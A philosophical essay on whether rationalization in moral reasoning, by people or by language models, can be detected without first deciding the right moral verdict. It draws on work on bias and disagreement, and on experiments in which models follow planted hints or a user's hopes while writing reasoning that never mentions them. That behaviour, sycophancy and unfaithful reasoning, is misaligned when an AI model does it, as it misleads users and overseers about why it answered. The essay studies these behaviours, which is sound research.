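# Whether rationalization can be identified without presupposing the correct moral verdict

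## What it means to judge moral reasoning without judging its conclusion

Rationalization, in the critical sense, is reasoning in which someone already leans towards a conclusion and then finds arguments that make it look well supported. People often accuse their opponents of it in moral disputes. Researchers now accuse language models of it too, since many models write out long reasoning before they answer a moral question. The accusation is about the reasoning, but it is unclear whether anyone can in practice check it by examining the reasoning alone, without first settling who is right about the moral question.

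Suppose a woman writes to a language model about her father, who has dementia. Years ago she promised him never to move him into a care home. Now she has a job offer abroad, and nobody else can look after him. She asks whether she may break the promise. The model first writes that she must keep it, because her father relied on her word and can no longer release her from it. It then writes that she made the promise before either of them knew how much care the illness would demand, and that he probably wanted to be safe and not abandoned, which a good home might now offer him better than she can. It concludes that she may break the promise.

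One reader of this text thinks the model noticed a consideration it had overlooked, while another finds the answer convenient because the woman plainly hoped for a yes and the model gave her reasons for one.

Promises like the woman's are a common source of anxiety for family caregivers, according to the KFF Health News column *Navigating Aging*. *Entangled in uncertainty*, a study of relatives caring for people with dementia, found that carers who had made such "naive" promises tended to put off the move until the last moment. When they gave in, they often called themselves "egoists", which is roughly the second reader's suspicion applied to themselves. The model's change of answer is also realistic. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports experiments that forced models to answer at successive points in their reasoning about everyday dilemmas. The answers sometimes flipped, and they often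 settled long before the reasoning ended.

The *verdict* is the model's answer to the moral question, here "she may break the promise". The *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the text the model writes while working towards the verdict. *Reconsideration* is a change in the verdict, or in confidence in it, that happens because the reasoner weighed reasons. The first of the two readers thinks the trace shows reconsideration.

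The term "reasoning trace" can mislead. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that it invites people to treat the text as a record of human-like steps of thought, and they ask researchers to drop such language. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) supports this worry, citing findings that these texts can misrepresent what drove an answer or justify an answer the model had in effect already reached. The term here therefore refers only to the text, and whether the reasons in it had anything to do with the verdict remains an open question in each case.

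### What rationalization is

*Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) gives the most useful definition for this dispute. On this account, a person rationalizes when a factor that does little to justify a conclusion, such as self-interest, makes them favour it and then biases how they search for and assess justifications. The resulting justifications do not mention the factor. The person must also accept them with at least some sincerity, so a deliberate lie does not count.

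Their main example is Dana, who buys a newspaper and gets a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She tells herself that a man who can't count change shouldn't be selling newspapers, that he sold her wet papers last week, and that everybody keeps the money in such cases. If she had seen a stranger keep the $20, she would have thought it plainly wrong. Her wish to keep the money determines her conclusion and explains why such flimsy arguments satisfy her.

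Rationalization is faulty because of what guides the search for reasons, not because the search begins after someone has reached a view. Schwitzgebel and Ellis think that searching afterwards is often perfectly legitimate, as when someone has good grounds to trust an intuition and looks for the argument behind it.

*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) offers one way to interpret the claim that a language model "favours" a conclusion. Mirtaheri and Belkin asked models each multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with a hint that pointed to a particular option, such as a remark that an expert had chosen it. They classed a model's reasoning as "motivated" if it switched to the hinted option and "aligned" if it would have picked that option anyway. The text alone may not reveal which kind of case it is, because a motivated model may write a trace that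 argues for the hinted option and never mentions the hint. Their sorting procedure compares the model's two answers with each other and with the hint, without using the correct answer. In the care-home case, the woman's evident hope serves as the hint, and the second reader is in effect accusing the model of *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to shift towards what the user appears to think or want.

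All of this describes how someone arrived at a conclusion and leaves open whether the conclusion is true. Suppose it is permissible for the woman to break her promise. The model could still have reached that conclusion because she wanted it to, in which case it rationalized even though the conclusion is true. Or suppose she must keep her promise. A model could weigh everything honestly, give slightly too much weight to the quality of modern care homes, and reach a false conclusion without rationalizing. Schwitzgebel and Ellis explicitly accept the first possibility, noting that even a habitual rationalizer will sometimes happen on powerful reasons.

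Such a case lacks what epistemologists call the *basing relation*, which holds between a belief and a reason when the person holds the belief for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* uses this relation to distinguish good reasons that help justify a person's belief from good reasons the person merely has. A trace can contain many reasons of the second kind. The basis of a belief can also change over time. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe "basis shifting", in which a person starts out biased, then finds fully satisfactory grounds and from then on holds the belief because of them. The person is then no longer rationalizing, although the verdict has stayed the same and an observer might notice no change.

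How would anyone tell? Schwitzgebel and Ellis propose two counterfactual tests:

- **Test A** removes the justifications. Would the person have stayed about as confident anyway, either by finding others or by giving up on justifying the view?
- **Test B** removes the preference. Would the person then have found those same justifications insufficient?

For the care-home trace, the question in Test A is whether the model would have reached "she may" some other way if the point about the unforeseen demands of the illness had not been available. The question in Test B is whether that point would have influenced the model if the woman had not seemed to want the job. A yes to either question points towards rationalization.

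Schwitzgebel and Ellis call the tests diagnostic and deny that either is necessary or sufficient. A strongly motivated reasoner may abandon a conclusion after finding no halfway plausible support for it, and so go undetected by Test A. A lucky rationalizer may find reasons that would have satisfied an unbiased judge, and so go undetected by Test B. Rationalization also comes in degrees, and a bias that leaves someone only slightly too confident hardly deserves the full accusation. Rival theories differ on what is essential to rationalization. In *Rationalization, Evidence, and Pretense*, D'Cruz (2014) argues that the rationalizer only pretends to inquire and aims at plausibility. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) argues that people invent the beliefs and desires that would have made a past action rational, and that this invention is often useful.

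### What a test might presuppose

A test for rationalization is *verdict-neutral* if someone can apply it without deciding which verdict on the case is correct. Applying such a test can still require substantial assumptions, and the ones the second reader would have to make depend on how the charge is supported.

The bluntest way is to argue from **the verdict** itself. She obviously must keep her promise, the reader says; nobody who weighed the matter honestly could miss that; so something other than honest weighing moved the model. This may even be a decent inference for someone who is already certain about the promise. It can do nothing to persuade the first reader, who thinks that the model got the answer right. (The philosopher Thomas Kelly's account of bias suggests that charges of this sort may lean on the verdict more often than the people making them realise.)

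The reader could instead run a *swap test*, which changes one supposedly irrelevant feature of a case and checks whether the verdict changes too. The woman sends the same facts, except that now she dreads the job and hopes to hear that she should stay. If the model now concludes that she must keep the promise, her hopes seem to have influenced the verdict. A person could make this argument without any opinion about the promise. The argument does need **a relevance assumption**, which specifies which features of a case, or which causes of a belief, bear on the moral question. Here, it assumes that what she hopes to hear has no bearing on what she may do.

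Most people would probably grant that, at least at first. But a small change in the test makes it contentious. Suppose the reader deletes the job offer and the verdict changes. The edit removes something the woman wants, but it also means that she no longer has to give up a career to keep her promise. Plenty of people think that what someone must give up to keep a promise bears on whether she may break it, so they would say the model has responded to a reason. Whether anyone can call a cause irrelevant without making a moral judgement is itself disputed.

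Schwitzgebel and Ellis also make assumptions about relevance. They discuss a study by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt in which people condemned a harmless, secret, one-off act of incest between adult siblings and offered a new justification each time the interviewer rebutted one. They find it natural to read this as rationalization because they think sexual disgust is poor evidence that an act is immoral. Someone who thinks disgust is a fair guide to wrongness could accept their definition and still reject the example.

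Finally, the reader could appeal to **a reasoning norm**, a general standard for thinking well that is not specific to any moral issue. Suppose the reasoner claims early in the trace that a promise binds without exception when the other person can no longer release you from it, but later treats this promise as having lapsed because circumstances changed, without withdrawing the earlier claim. This would be a contradiction even in a trace about tax law. The reader can spot it without taking a view about the promise or about whether the woman's hopes or career should count. But it is weak evidence of rationalization, because honest reasoners often contradict themselves and a skilful rationalizer will take care not to.

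Other norms come closer to the definition but are harder to apply. One is "scrutinise the arguments on both sides equally". Uneven scrutiny is a large part of biased assessment, but Schwitzgebel and Ellis point out that it is sometimes warranted. For example, a study from an ice cream manufacturers' lobby showing that ice cream adds three years to your life deserves extra scrutiny. A norm like "take account of everything relevant" is worded generally, but nobody can apply it to the care-home trace without a list of what is relevant there.

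Whether rationalization can be identified "without presupposing the correct moral verdict" therefore depends on how much the phrase rules out. If it rules out only assuming an answer to the woman's question, Schwitzgebel and Ellis's definition seems to meet the requirement, because it does not mention the answer. If it rules out moral assumptions of any kind, the definition is harder to defend, because somebody has to decide in each case which factors have "little justificatory relevance", and for a moral question that is hard to do without making moral assumptions. If it rules out every standard of good thinking, rationalization cannot be identified under that restriction, since calling reasoning biased means holding it to some standard. Most of the real disagreement is about the second reading. Assumptions about relevance can also come close to settling the verdict. A reader who holds that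 neither the cost to the woman nor any change in her father's needs can count against a promise has not quite said that she must keep it, but has left few possible reasons for breaking it.

### Why this matters for language models

People bring models moral questions on which there is no agreed answer, so researchers cannot just mark the answers right or wrong. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar complain in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations mostly check whether models match human judgements. Several groups now evaluate the reasoning instead, and some ask raters to make almost the same judgement that the two readers of the care-home trace disagree about. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters read 100 traces and marked the self-checking in them as "strong" if it showed genuine engagement that might have changed the model's direction, and "weak" if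 it was surface hedging.

*MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025), the largest effort of this kind, scores reasoning traces against 23,018 criteria that 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion carries a weight between −3 and +3, and a language model checks which ones a trace meets. For many commercial models, the trace is itself a generated summary of the original text. The benchmark mostly avoids judging verdicts, though about 8% of the criteria concern harmful or illegal advice and so restrict what a model may recommend. It still relies on assumptions about relevance, because the largest group of criteria, about 39%, covers whether the trace identifies the considerations that matter.

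The experts' lists are open to challenge on this point. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had 11 models write their own checklists. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, chosen because the human lists seemed to have the most to add, they counted 5,748 instances of a consideration that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 of one that appeared only in the human list. The counts don't measure how good the extra considerations are, and another language model helped with the counting. But if a fair share of the models' additions are reasonable, a model can lose marks for reasoning about something the experts did not think of, even if everyone agrees on the verdict.

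*MoReBench* also checks whether its scores favour one side. For 30 of its dilemmas, one group of experts wrote high-quality reasoning for a randomly assigned conclusion, and a second group did the same for the opposite conclusion. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance (p = 0.56). Thirty dilemmas are too few to rule out a small bias, but a large one looks unlikely, so it seems possible to score moral reasoning in a way that is roughly neutral between verdicts.

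Detecting rationalization is a different matter, as the same experiment suggests. The first group argued for whichever side they drew, so the merits of the case played no part in choosing the conclusion, yet their reasoning scored about as well as anyone's. These experts were not rationalizing, since they knew what they were doing and did not have to believe their own arguments. But reasoning can evidently score well even when the stated reasons did not lead the writer to the conclusion, and the two readers of the care-home trace disagree about whether its stated reasons led to its conclusion.

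## The argument that a charge of rationalization assumes the other side is wrong

The two readers of the care-home trace could easily disagree about the promise as well as the reasoning. Suppose the reader who suspects rationalization thinks the woman must keep her promise, and the reader who sees reconsideration thinks she may break it. Each may then have based their judgment of the reasoning directly on their opinion about the promise. If so, the first reader is using "rationalization" as little more than an insulting term for reaching the wrong answer.

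Kelly's *Bias* (2022) contains most of what a serious version of this argument needs. Kelly defends the norm-theoretic account, on which a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. He illustrates it with three archers. One usually hits the target. Another usually misses, but her misses follow no pattern. The third, who stands for the biased person, keeps missing low and to the left because of a hitch in his shooting form.

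Departing from a norm counts as bias only if people really ought to follow that norm. A couple who share the housework equally in a society that leaves it to women depart from a custom, but that doesn't make them biased. The departure also has to have a pattern. Kelly's "unbiased jerk" violates a genuine norm of respect but is equally rude to everybody.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis define rationalization as involving a biased search for justifications. Combined with Kelly's account, their definition gives the following argument:

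1. Rationalization is a kind of biased reasoning.
2. To be biased is to depart systematically from a genuine norm.
3. On a moral question, the norm is to get the answer right.
4. So anyone with a view on the question must think that people who keep disagreeing in the same direction are biased, and anyone who shares those people's view must deny it.
5. So nobody can tell whether a piece of moral reasoning is rationalization without first deciding who is right.

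Kelly accepts the account of bias and something close to the claim about people who keep disagreeing, but he does not go as far as the final step. He argues that in many disagreements, rationality requires us to attribute bias to the other side even when we have no information about their psychology or how they formed their opinions.

To see why the claim about dissenters is plausible, suppose the second reader looks at a hundred of the model's answers about promises that have become a burden. In ninety of them, the model says the person need not keep the promise. She thinks nearly all of the promises were binding, so she can conclude that the model repeatedly errs in the same direction without reading any of its reasoning traces. The first reader thinks most of the promises had lapsed, and so judges most of the same answers correct.

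Kelly calls this the *perspectival character* of bias attributions. Part of it is psychological, since people's political opinions, for example, predictably affect whom they consider biased about politics. But Kelly thinks people's opinions also affect whom they ought rationally to consider biased. Similarly, if I trust my watch and the station clock is always five minutes ahead of it, I have to think the station clock is fast. Someone who trusts the station clock has to think my watch is slow. Neither of us has made a mistake in reasoning or learned anything about how either clock works.

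This would also explain why people so often trade accusations of bias without settling anything. Kelly (2023), in *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot*, discusses the retort "you only think that I'm biased because you're biased!" On his account the retort can be reasonable. If the accusation follows from the accuser's view of the topic, and I think that view is slanted, then I have the same sort of ground for accusing them.

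### Testing the premises

The claim about dissenters needs a pattern of disagreement, and people often make the charge without one. Two people with contrary views must each think the other *mistaken*, as Kelly argues about a religious student who believes the doctrines of his own faith but won't say that those who hold incompatible beliefs are wrong. They need not think each other biased, because any of the three archers, including the good one, could miss once. A review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse takes him to hold that two equally informed people with contrary political views must each think the other biased. Political opinions tend to come in bundles, so the pattern is often there in politics, but the rule doesn't hold in general. The readers of the care-home trace have only one verdict in front of them, so even if the second reader is certain that it is wrong, that isn't enough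 to make it biased in Kelly's sense.

A pattern of error does not always amount to bias either. In basketball, a defender who slides sideways into the path of the player with the ball commits a foul called blocking. One reviewer of the book describes a referee who always penalises the player with the ball instead, whichever team that player is on. His errors are predictable, yet most people would call him incompetent rather than biased, since he favours nobody.

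Kelly has some room to reply. Johnson (2024) explains in *Varieties of Bias* that theories of this sort offer an "explication", a tidied-up version of a messy concept, and don't try to fit every ordinary use of the word. Kelly also distinguishes pejorative from non-pejorative senses of "bias" to deal with counterexamples. Berker (2025) attacks that distinction in *Comments on Kelly*, and Kelly responds in *In Defense of Bias*.

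Whoever is right about the word, the referee example is a problem for the argument about rationalization. A model that nearly always tells people they may break burdensome promises might be like the referee. It might apply a mistaken principle, such as "a promise lapses once circumstances change", to everyone who asks, whatever they hope to hear. It would then be wrong in one direction even though nothing had distorted its search for reasons.

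Kelly's notion of bias is also wider than faulty reasoning. Kelly argues in *Some Surprising Truths about Bias* that a social environment can make people biased even when nothing is going wrong in their own thinking. Suppose someone's parents, teachers and books all treated promises to one's family as unbreakable, and she reasons carefully from what they taught her. If they were wrong, she will be wrong too, repeatedly and in the same direction. She may well be biased in Kelly's sense, but she isn't rationalizing. This is the most serious flaw in the argument, because the bias we must attribute to persistent dissenters may not distort how they look for and assess reasons.

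Like rationalization, a biased process can produce a correct answer, and an unbiased process can produce a wrong one. The review in Public Discourse gives the example of a pollster who interviews a thousand people from one small Californian city. That is a biased way to sample a country, but the result is unbiased if the city happens to match the nation. A random procedure can also produce a badly skewed description. In a chapter of *Reason, Bias, and Inquiry* (Ballantyne and Dunning 2022), Kelly and Sarah McGrath themselves argue that facts about bias typically rest on facts about processes. If so, anyone looking for bias should study how a person reached a verdict and treat the verdict's distance from the truth as at most a clue.

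The premise that the norm is to get the answer right is also doubtful. Truth is only one of the norms Kelly recognises, alongside rationality, justice and respect. The reviewer who came up with the referee example points out that people long ago followed their evidence when they concluded that the sun goes round the earth. They were all wrong in the same way, but it seems odd to call them biased for it. If the relevant norm is one of reasoning, such as following the evidence, a reader can accuse the model of violating it without knowing whether the woman may break her promise.

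Johnson defends a rival account, the functional account, which leaves correctness out of the definition of bias. It defines a bias as whatever steers a thinker towards one conclusion when the evidence fits several. For example, the human visual system assumes that light comes from above, which is why some shaded circles on a flat page look like bumps. Calling this assumption a bias implies nothing about whether it misleads people, and usually it doesn't. On this account, showing that someone is biased would not show that they are likely to be wrong, but "biased" is also useless as an accusation, because everyone who learns from experience is biased in this sense. Johnson accepts that a further theory has to separate bad biases from good ones, and people in a moral dispute may well disagree about that too. Kelly replies in *In Defense of Bias* that many paradigmatic cases of bias aren't best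 understood this way.

Even if all these objections failed, the final step wouldn't follow. The perspectival argument shows at most that a verdict is *enough* for a charge of bias, but its conclusion is that a verdict is *necessary*. Imagine a spectator who can see the archer and where the arrows land, but not the target. If the arrows form a tight cluster, the spectator can't tell whether the archer is excellent or has a flaw that shifts every shot the same way. But suppose the cluster moves left whenever the archer's friend stands on the left. As long as nobody has moved the target, the spectator can work out, without ever seeing it, that something else is affecting where the arrows land.

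### Charges that do not start from the verdict

Some philosophers think that a charge of bias should never start from the verdict. When people learn that others disagree with them, they should work out, among other things, how far to trust those others. Under the *independence requirement* that Christensen (2011) discusses in *Disagreement, Question-Begging, and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, this assessment mustn't depend on their own initial reasoning about the disputed matter. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, gives an example of reasoning the requirement forbids: McCoy disagrees with me about something, but I'm right about it, so McCoy is wrong and I can ignore the disagreement.

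Christensen illustrates a legitimate charge with a music contest for high-school students. You are convinced that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man next to you thinks the opposite, and then you find out that he is Aksel's father. You can now give his opinion less weight for a reason that doesn't depend on how well Kirsten played. Somebody who had slept through the contest could discount his opinion on the same grounds, but they still wouldn't know who played better, because Aksel may have played better even if his father is biased.

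The independence requirement is stricter than verdict-neutrality. Deleting the job offer is a verdict-neutral test, but the second reader can use it against the model only if she believes the burden on the woman can't count against a promise. If that belief is a large part of why she thinks the promise binds, she is relying on a step in her own reasoning about the case, which Christensen's requirement rules out.

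That may be a reason to think the requirement is too strict. Kotilainen argues that people who disagree often share a large body of evidence that could settle the dispute without begging the question, even where using it would violate the requirement. For instance, both readers might agree that the father's current wishes matter a great deal. If the trace gets those wishes wrong, either reader could fairly object, even though the wishes were part of their own reasoning from the start.

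Ballantyne distinguishes four ways of arguing that someone who disagrees is biased, meaning disposed to form inaccurate or unreasonable opinions on the matter. He asks when each would justify keeping one's own view. The same four strategies can help determine how much a charge of rationalization depends on assuming a particular moral verdict.

The crudest way to argue that an opponent is biased is *dogmatic dismissal*. I reason that I am right, so you are wrong. You have the same evidence and abilities as I do, and you haven't just slipped up, so the best explanation is bias. Its first premise is the moral verdict in dispute. Anyone can use it in any moral dispute, and Ballantyne objects to this because it would let people dismiss even those they recognise as better judges than themselves.

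Dogmatic dismissal resembles the inference that Kelly thinks rationality sometimes requires, but the two positions can be reconciled. Someone who trusts her watch has to think a station clock that is ahead of it is fast, but she can't then cite the clock's error as evidence that her watch is right. Similarly, the second reader's beliefs about promises may commit her to thinking that the model is biased about them. This gives her beliefs no extra support, and it gives the first reader no reason to accept the charge.

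A more careful accuser might appeal to *unresponsiveness to compelling evidence*. Ballantyne takes his example from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who considers clever and apparently sincere members of the Flat Earth Society. They have seen the photographs from space and still believe that the earth is flat, so van Inwagen concludes that they are "intellectually perverse". To use this test against a moral opponent, an accuser usually has to claim both that her answer is correct and that the evidence leaves no reasonable alternative.

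It is sometimes fair to assume that the other side is wrong. Nobody needs to treat a defence of slavery as a reasonable reading of the evidence. But the assumption is rarely fair on contested questions, and Ballantyne notes that van Inwagen and David Lewis both doubt that philosophy has any knockdown arguments for substantive claims. The evidence might instead compel people to be *unsure*, and then a reader could criticise a very confident trace without taking a side. That criticism would apply equally to a confident trace for the opposite verdict.

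The case of Aksel's father is an example of *attributing a biasing factor*. The accuser needs reason to believe that some factor tends to bias judgements of this kind, and that it was present. She must also know of no "enlightening" factor that would counteract it. If Aksel's father were a professional contest judge trained to avoid favouritism, the charge would no longer be justified. Ballantyne suggests adding that the accuser must have properly looked for enlightening factors, since otherwise she could meet the condition by not looking.

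None of this requires a verdict on the case in hand. Kelly's opening example in *Bias* is partly a charge of this kind. Plato suggested that true courage is most likely to be found among philosophers, and Kelly remarks that this is implausible but also suspicious, because it is the sort of answer one would expect only from a philosopher. Judging the answer implausible requires a view about courage, but someone with no opinion about which people are bravest could still share the suspicion, because it depends largely on who is speaking.

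Biasing factors are easy to find on every side of a moral dispute. The second reader can point out that the woman obviously wanted a yes and that language models tend to please their users. But suppose the reader herself once turned down a job to keep a promise like this one. She then has a motive to believe that such promises bind, and her strategy of pointing to bias may, as Ballantyne warns, "explode in our hands". The same experience may also improve her judgement, because she knows what keeping the promise involves. Personal experience often both biases and informs moral judgement, and it is hard to say which effect is stronger without some idea of what a sound judgement would be.

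Ballantyne also gives several reasons for caution about how well people apply this strategy. They sometimes overestimate how biased others are. They also blame character when circumstances are responsible, as when an onlooker sees a cyclist crash and assumes he is reckless, though he is a good rider who was late for an appointment. And people who think of themselves as objective tend to look for factors that bias their opponents and not for factors that enlighten them. He still thinks the strategy works in easy cases, such as Aksel's father or climate researchers paid by the oil industry. His doubts concern harder disputes, which include most contested moral questions.

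It is also hard to show that a factor biases moral judgment without assuming a moral verdict. To test whether parents favor their own children when judging music contests, one could compare their scores with those of judges who have no child competing. Moral questions have no neutral scores to use for comparison. An accuser can appeal to history and say that financial interest distorted what slaveholders believed about slavery, but this is evidence of distortion only to someone who thinks slavery was wrong. Practically everyone now accepts that assumption, and it isn't about the promise, but it is still a moral verdict.

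The remaining strategy comes from the philosopher Richard Fumerton. He admits that he risks "sounding like a bit of a jerk", but writes that he has more self-knowledge than many other academics and that this gives him a more neutral perspective on a range of philosophical and political issues. Ballantyne reconstructs this as the *self-exculpating* strategy, in which someone argues that one side has made a mistake because of bias, that they themselves are not biased, and that the mistake must therefore be the other side's.

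Together, the premises of this argument imply that the other side is mistaken, even though neither mentions the disputed question. Anyone who accepts them has therefore settled the moral question without examining it, which ought to make people suspicious of the premise about their own neutrality. Ballantyne compares people in this position to a pilot flying at high altitude who knows that a lack of oxygen could be impairing her judgement. Her fuel calculations will seem fine to her whether or not she is impaired, so rechecking them doesn't help much, and she needs something like an oxygen detector.

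Psychologists have often found that introspection is a poor detector of bias, and Kelly argues that even God couldn't have made us creatures who reliably detect our own biases this way. Roughly, someone who asks herself whether her opinions about promises are biased has to measure them against what she takes to be the truth about promises, so they will nearly always seem unbiased. If that is right, the self-exculpating strategy still presupposes a moral verdict, because her confidence in her own neutrality depends on one. Anyone in a moral dispute can use the strategy, but usually no better than the other side can. Machuca argues similarly that in disagreements generally, personal information and self-trust can rarely break the symmetry in one's own favour.

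Without the claim to be neutral, there is still an inference that doesn't depend on which verdict is correct. Bernáth and Tőzsér (2021), in *The biased nature of philosophical beliefs in the light of peer disagreement*, argue that differences in evidence can't explain why leading experts in philosophy permanently disagree, and they infer that the experts' most precious beliefs are biased. They don't need to decide which experts are right. But the argument counts against almost everyone, so a reader can't use it to determine which of two traces is the rationalization.

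### Whether being unbiased is enough

So far, the second reader seems to need some ground for the charge that is independent of her verdict, but Kelly denies that she always does. Suppose she has in fact considered the promise without bias and the first reader hasn't. Kelly holds that an unbiased believer is generally in a stronger position than a biased one to resist pressure to give up her view, even if neither can produce independent evidence about who is biased. Matheson (2024), in *Disagreement, Skepticism, and Begging the Question*, reads him as saying that someone who isn't biased can rely on that very fact to conclude that the person who disagrees with her is biased.

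According to Matheson, Kelly supports this with two parallels from recent epistemology. One is that some question-begging reasoning seems permissible. If a radical sceptic suggests that you are a brain in a vat, you might reasonably reply that you have hands and therefore aren't, although the sceptic won't accept your premise. The other is that people in good and bad cases can be entitled to believe different things, even when the cases feel alike. A person who is awake may know that she is awake, although someone dreaming that he is awake would feel just as sure. By analogy, the unbiased reader may be entitled to a confidence that the biased reader only seems entitled to.

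Matheson argues that each parallel faces significant obstacles and that Kelly's response also fails to take the "new evil demon" intuition seriously. The intuition comes from a thought experiment about two people with identical experiences, one living in a normal world and the other systematically deceived by a demon. Most people feel that the victim's beliefs, though nearly all false, are just as reasonable as the other person's. If two readers have been equally careful and everything seems the same to them, someone who shares this intuition will find it hard to see why an undetected bias in one of them should mean they may reasonably believe different things.

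In *Bias Defended* (2024), Kelly defends his account of how people attribute bias in disagreements and repeats that an unbiased believer will *generally* be better placed to resist sceptical pressure. This allows for cases in which an unbiased person ought to back down. In reply to another critic, he defends a "modest as opposed to an ambitious" response to scepticism. In epistemology, a modest response usually aims to explain how our beliefs can be justified, without trying to convince the sceptic.

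That kind of modesty may suit a believer who wants to know whether to keep her view, but it is much less useful for identifying rationalization. If Kelly is right, the unbiased reader may be justified in calling the trace a rationalization, but the biased reader will feel just as entitled to reject the charge, and an observer cannot tell which reader is biased. Kelly expects the difference to grow over time, because unbiased people tend to choose better sources and become more accurate, while biased people trust sources that share their slant. This too would look much the same from both sides. Kelly and Matheson therefore disagree about what a person may believe once she has relied on her verdict, and settling that disagreement either way would not give the first reader a reason to change his mind.

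The argument built on Kelly's account discredits charges that rest on the verdict alone, and people who reject that verdict aren't being stubborn when they ignore such charges. But the argument doesn't apply to charges like the one against Aksel's father, which rest on a biasing factor and need a relevance assumption instead. Everyone at the contest would agree that a father's love has no bearing on how well his son played. It is less clear that people could agree on whether what moves someone to a moral verdict has any bearing on it, or that they could do so without drawing on their moral views.

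## Whether the cause of a change can be called irrelevant without a moral judgement

Accusing someone of rationalization means claiming that a certain factor led them to a verdict and that this factor has little bearing on whether the verdict is right. Researchers have become fairly good at establishing the first claim for language models, but mostly in experiments where the second is trivial because they planted the factor themselves.

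### Finding out what moved a model

One early method checks whether the reasoning trace made any difference to the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a model write out reasoning for multiple-choice questions. They then cut each trace off after each sentence, starting with no reasoning, and made the model answer from what was left. If the answer never changes, it was in effect fixed before the model wrote anything. The trace changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. The researchers also planted a mistake in the middle of a trace and let the model continue from there. This test ranked the tasks in almost the same order.

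These figures come from a 2023 model whose traces averaged four sentences, so they are a poor guide to current systems, but the method is still useful. *Think Before You Lie* used a version of it in experiments on everyday dilemmas. The method is verdict-neutral because it doesn't use the answer key. Someone could apply it to the care-home trace by cutting the trace off just after the passage in favour of keeping the promise. If the model already answers "she may" at that point, that passage probably had little influence on the verdict.

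Truncation can't separate rationalization from legitimate argument. Lanham and colleagues point out that a trace can be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model reached its answer, even if the model wrote it after settling on that answer. A trace that changed the answer may still be unfaithful. If the trace made no difference, the test doesn't show what determined the answer.

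A specific cause is easier to find when researchers introduce it themselves. Mirtaheri and Belkin, who sort a model's answers by whether a hint changed them, also looked for the difference inside the model. They used three small open models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B) and four sets of questions, covering general knowledge, algebra, school science and common sense. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer inserted as if the model had given it, or a formatting tag that labelled one option as correct. They then trained *probes*, which are simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples, to predict from the model's internal activity whether it would switch to the hinted option because of the hint. They left out traces that mentioned the hint and tested the probes on questions not used in training.

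Even before the model began reasoning, probes of its internal state had AUCs between 65% and 82%, depending on the model, questions and hint. The AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 50%. For comparison, Mirtaheri and Belkin gave another language model, GPT-5 nano, the complete traces and a description of how the hints worked, and asked it which answers the hint had caused and which the first model would have given anyway. The early probes did about as well as GPT-5 nano, and probes applied after the reasoning did better, though only slightly for Llama.

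An AUC of 65% to 82% is good evidence that the models often lean towards the hint from the start, but it is too low to establish that any particular trace is a rationalization. Mirtaheri and Belkin also acknowledge that they don't know which features the probes pick up, or whether those features help to cause the behaviour. Finding the hint inside the model would be weak evidence that the hint influenced the answer. Separate probes identified which option the hint had favoured, with over 86% accuracy for Qwen and Gemma at the end of the trace, and they worked even when the model had not followed the hint. Similarly, evidence that a model represents what the woman in the care-home case hopes to hear would not show that her hopes affected its verdict.

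The experiment has a clear interpretation because Mirtaheri and Belkin know that the hint is no reason for the answer. They attached a hint to every option in turn, right or wrong, so it carries no information about which one is correct. The model has no access to this fact. A remark that an expert chose option A looks like testimony, and people often reasonably change their minds on expert testimony. The model's behaviour is suspect largely because it then gives other grounds for A and doesn't mention the expert.

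Suppose someone repeats the experiment with thousands of dilemmas like the woman's, once with a job offer and once without. They label a trace "motivated" if the job offer changes the verdict from "she must keep the promise" to "she may break it", and train a probe to predict the label. The probe might be as accurate as the original ones. But the reader who suspects rationalization would say it detects the effect of a temptation, and the other reader would say it detects the model giving weight to a legitimate interest. A better probe wouldn't settle their disagreement, because they already agree that the job offer changed the verdict.

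### Greene and Berker on morally irrelevant factors

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about human brains. In the essay *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, the psychologist Joshua Greene argued that deontological philosophy is "to a large extent an exercise in moral rationalization". Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, whereas consequentialists judge acts by their results.

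The evidence comes mainly from trolley cases. Most people think it is acceptable to steer a runaway trolley away from five workmen and onto a track where it will kill one. But most think it is wrong to push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop the trolley with his body, although this would also kill one person and save five. Greene proposed that the footbridge verdict comes from an automatic emotional response to close-up violence, while the verdict about steering comes from slower, more deliberate reasoning. He supported this partly with brain scans.

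In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, Berker (2009) examines several arguments from this theory to the conclusion that people should distrust deontological intuitions. One argument is that the emotional response is a quick rule of thumb, and such rules are unreliable. Berker replies that psychologists can identify faulty rules of thumb about probability because they know the right answers, whereas the right answers in ethics are in dispute.

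He thinks the best version has two premises. The first is that the emotional process behind deontological intuitions responds to whether a harm is "personal", roughly whether someone inflicts it up close. The second is that whether a harm is personal in this sense is morally irrelevant. The conclusion is that these intuitions deserve less trust than consequentialist ones.

Scientists can test the premise about what the process responds to, but no experiment can show that the factor is morally irrelevant. That judgement has to come from moral reflection. Berker adds that once it has been made, the brain scans contribute nothing. The argument would be just as good without the word "emotional", or if a single mental faculty produced both kinds of intuition. A deontologist can also use the same argument against consequentialist intuitions, saying that they fail to respond to things that *are*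 relevant, such as the difference between harming one person to benefit another and asking someone to accept a burden for their own benefit. The two sides are then disagreeing, as before, about which features of an act matter.

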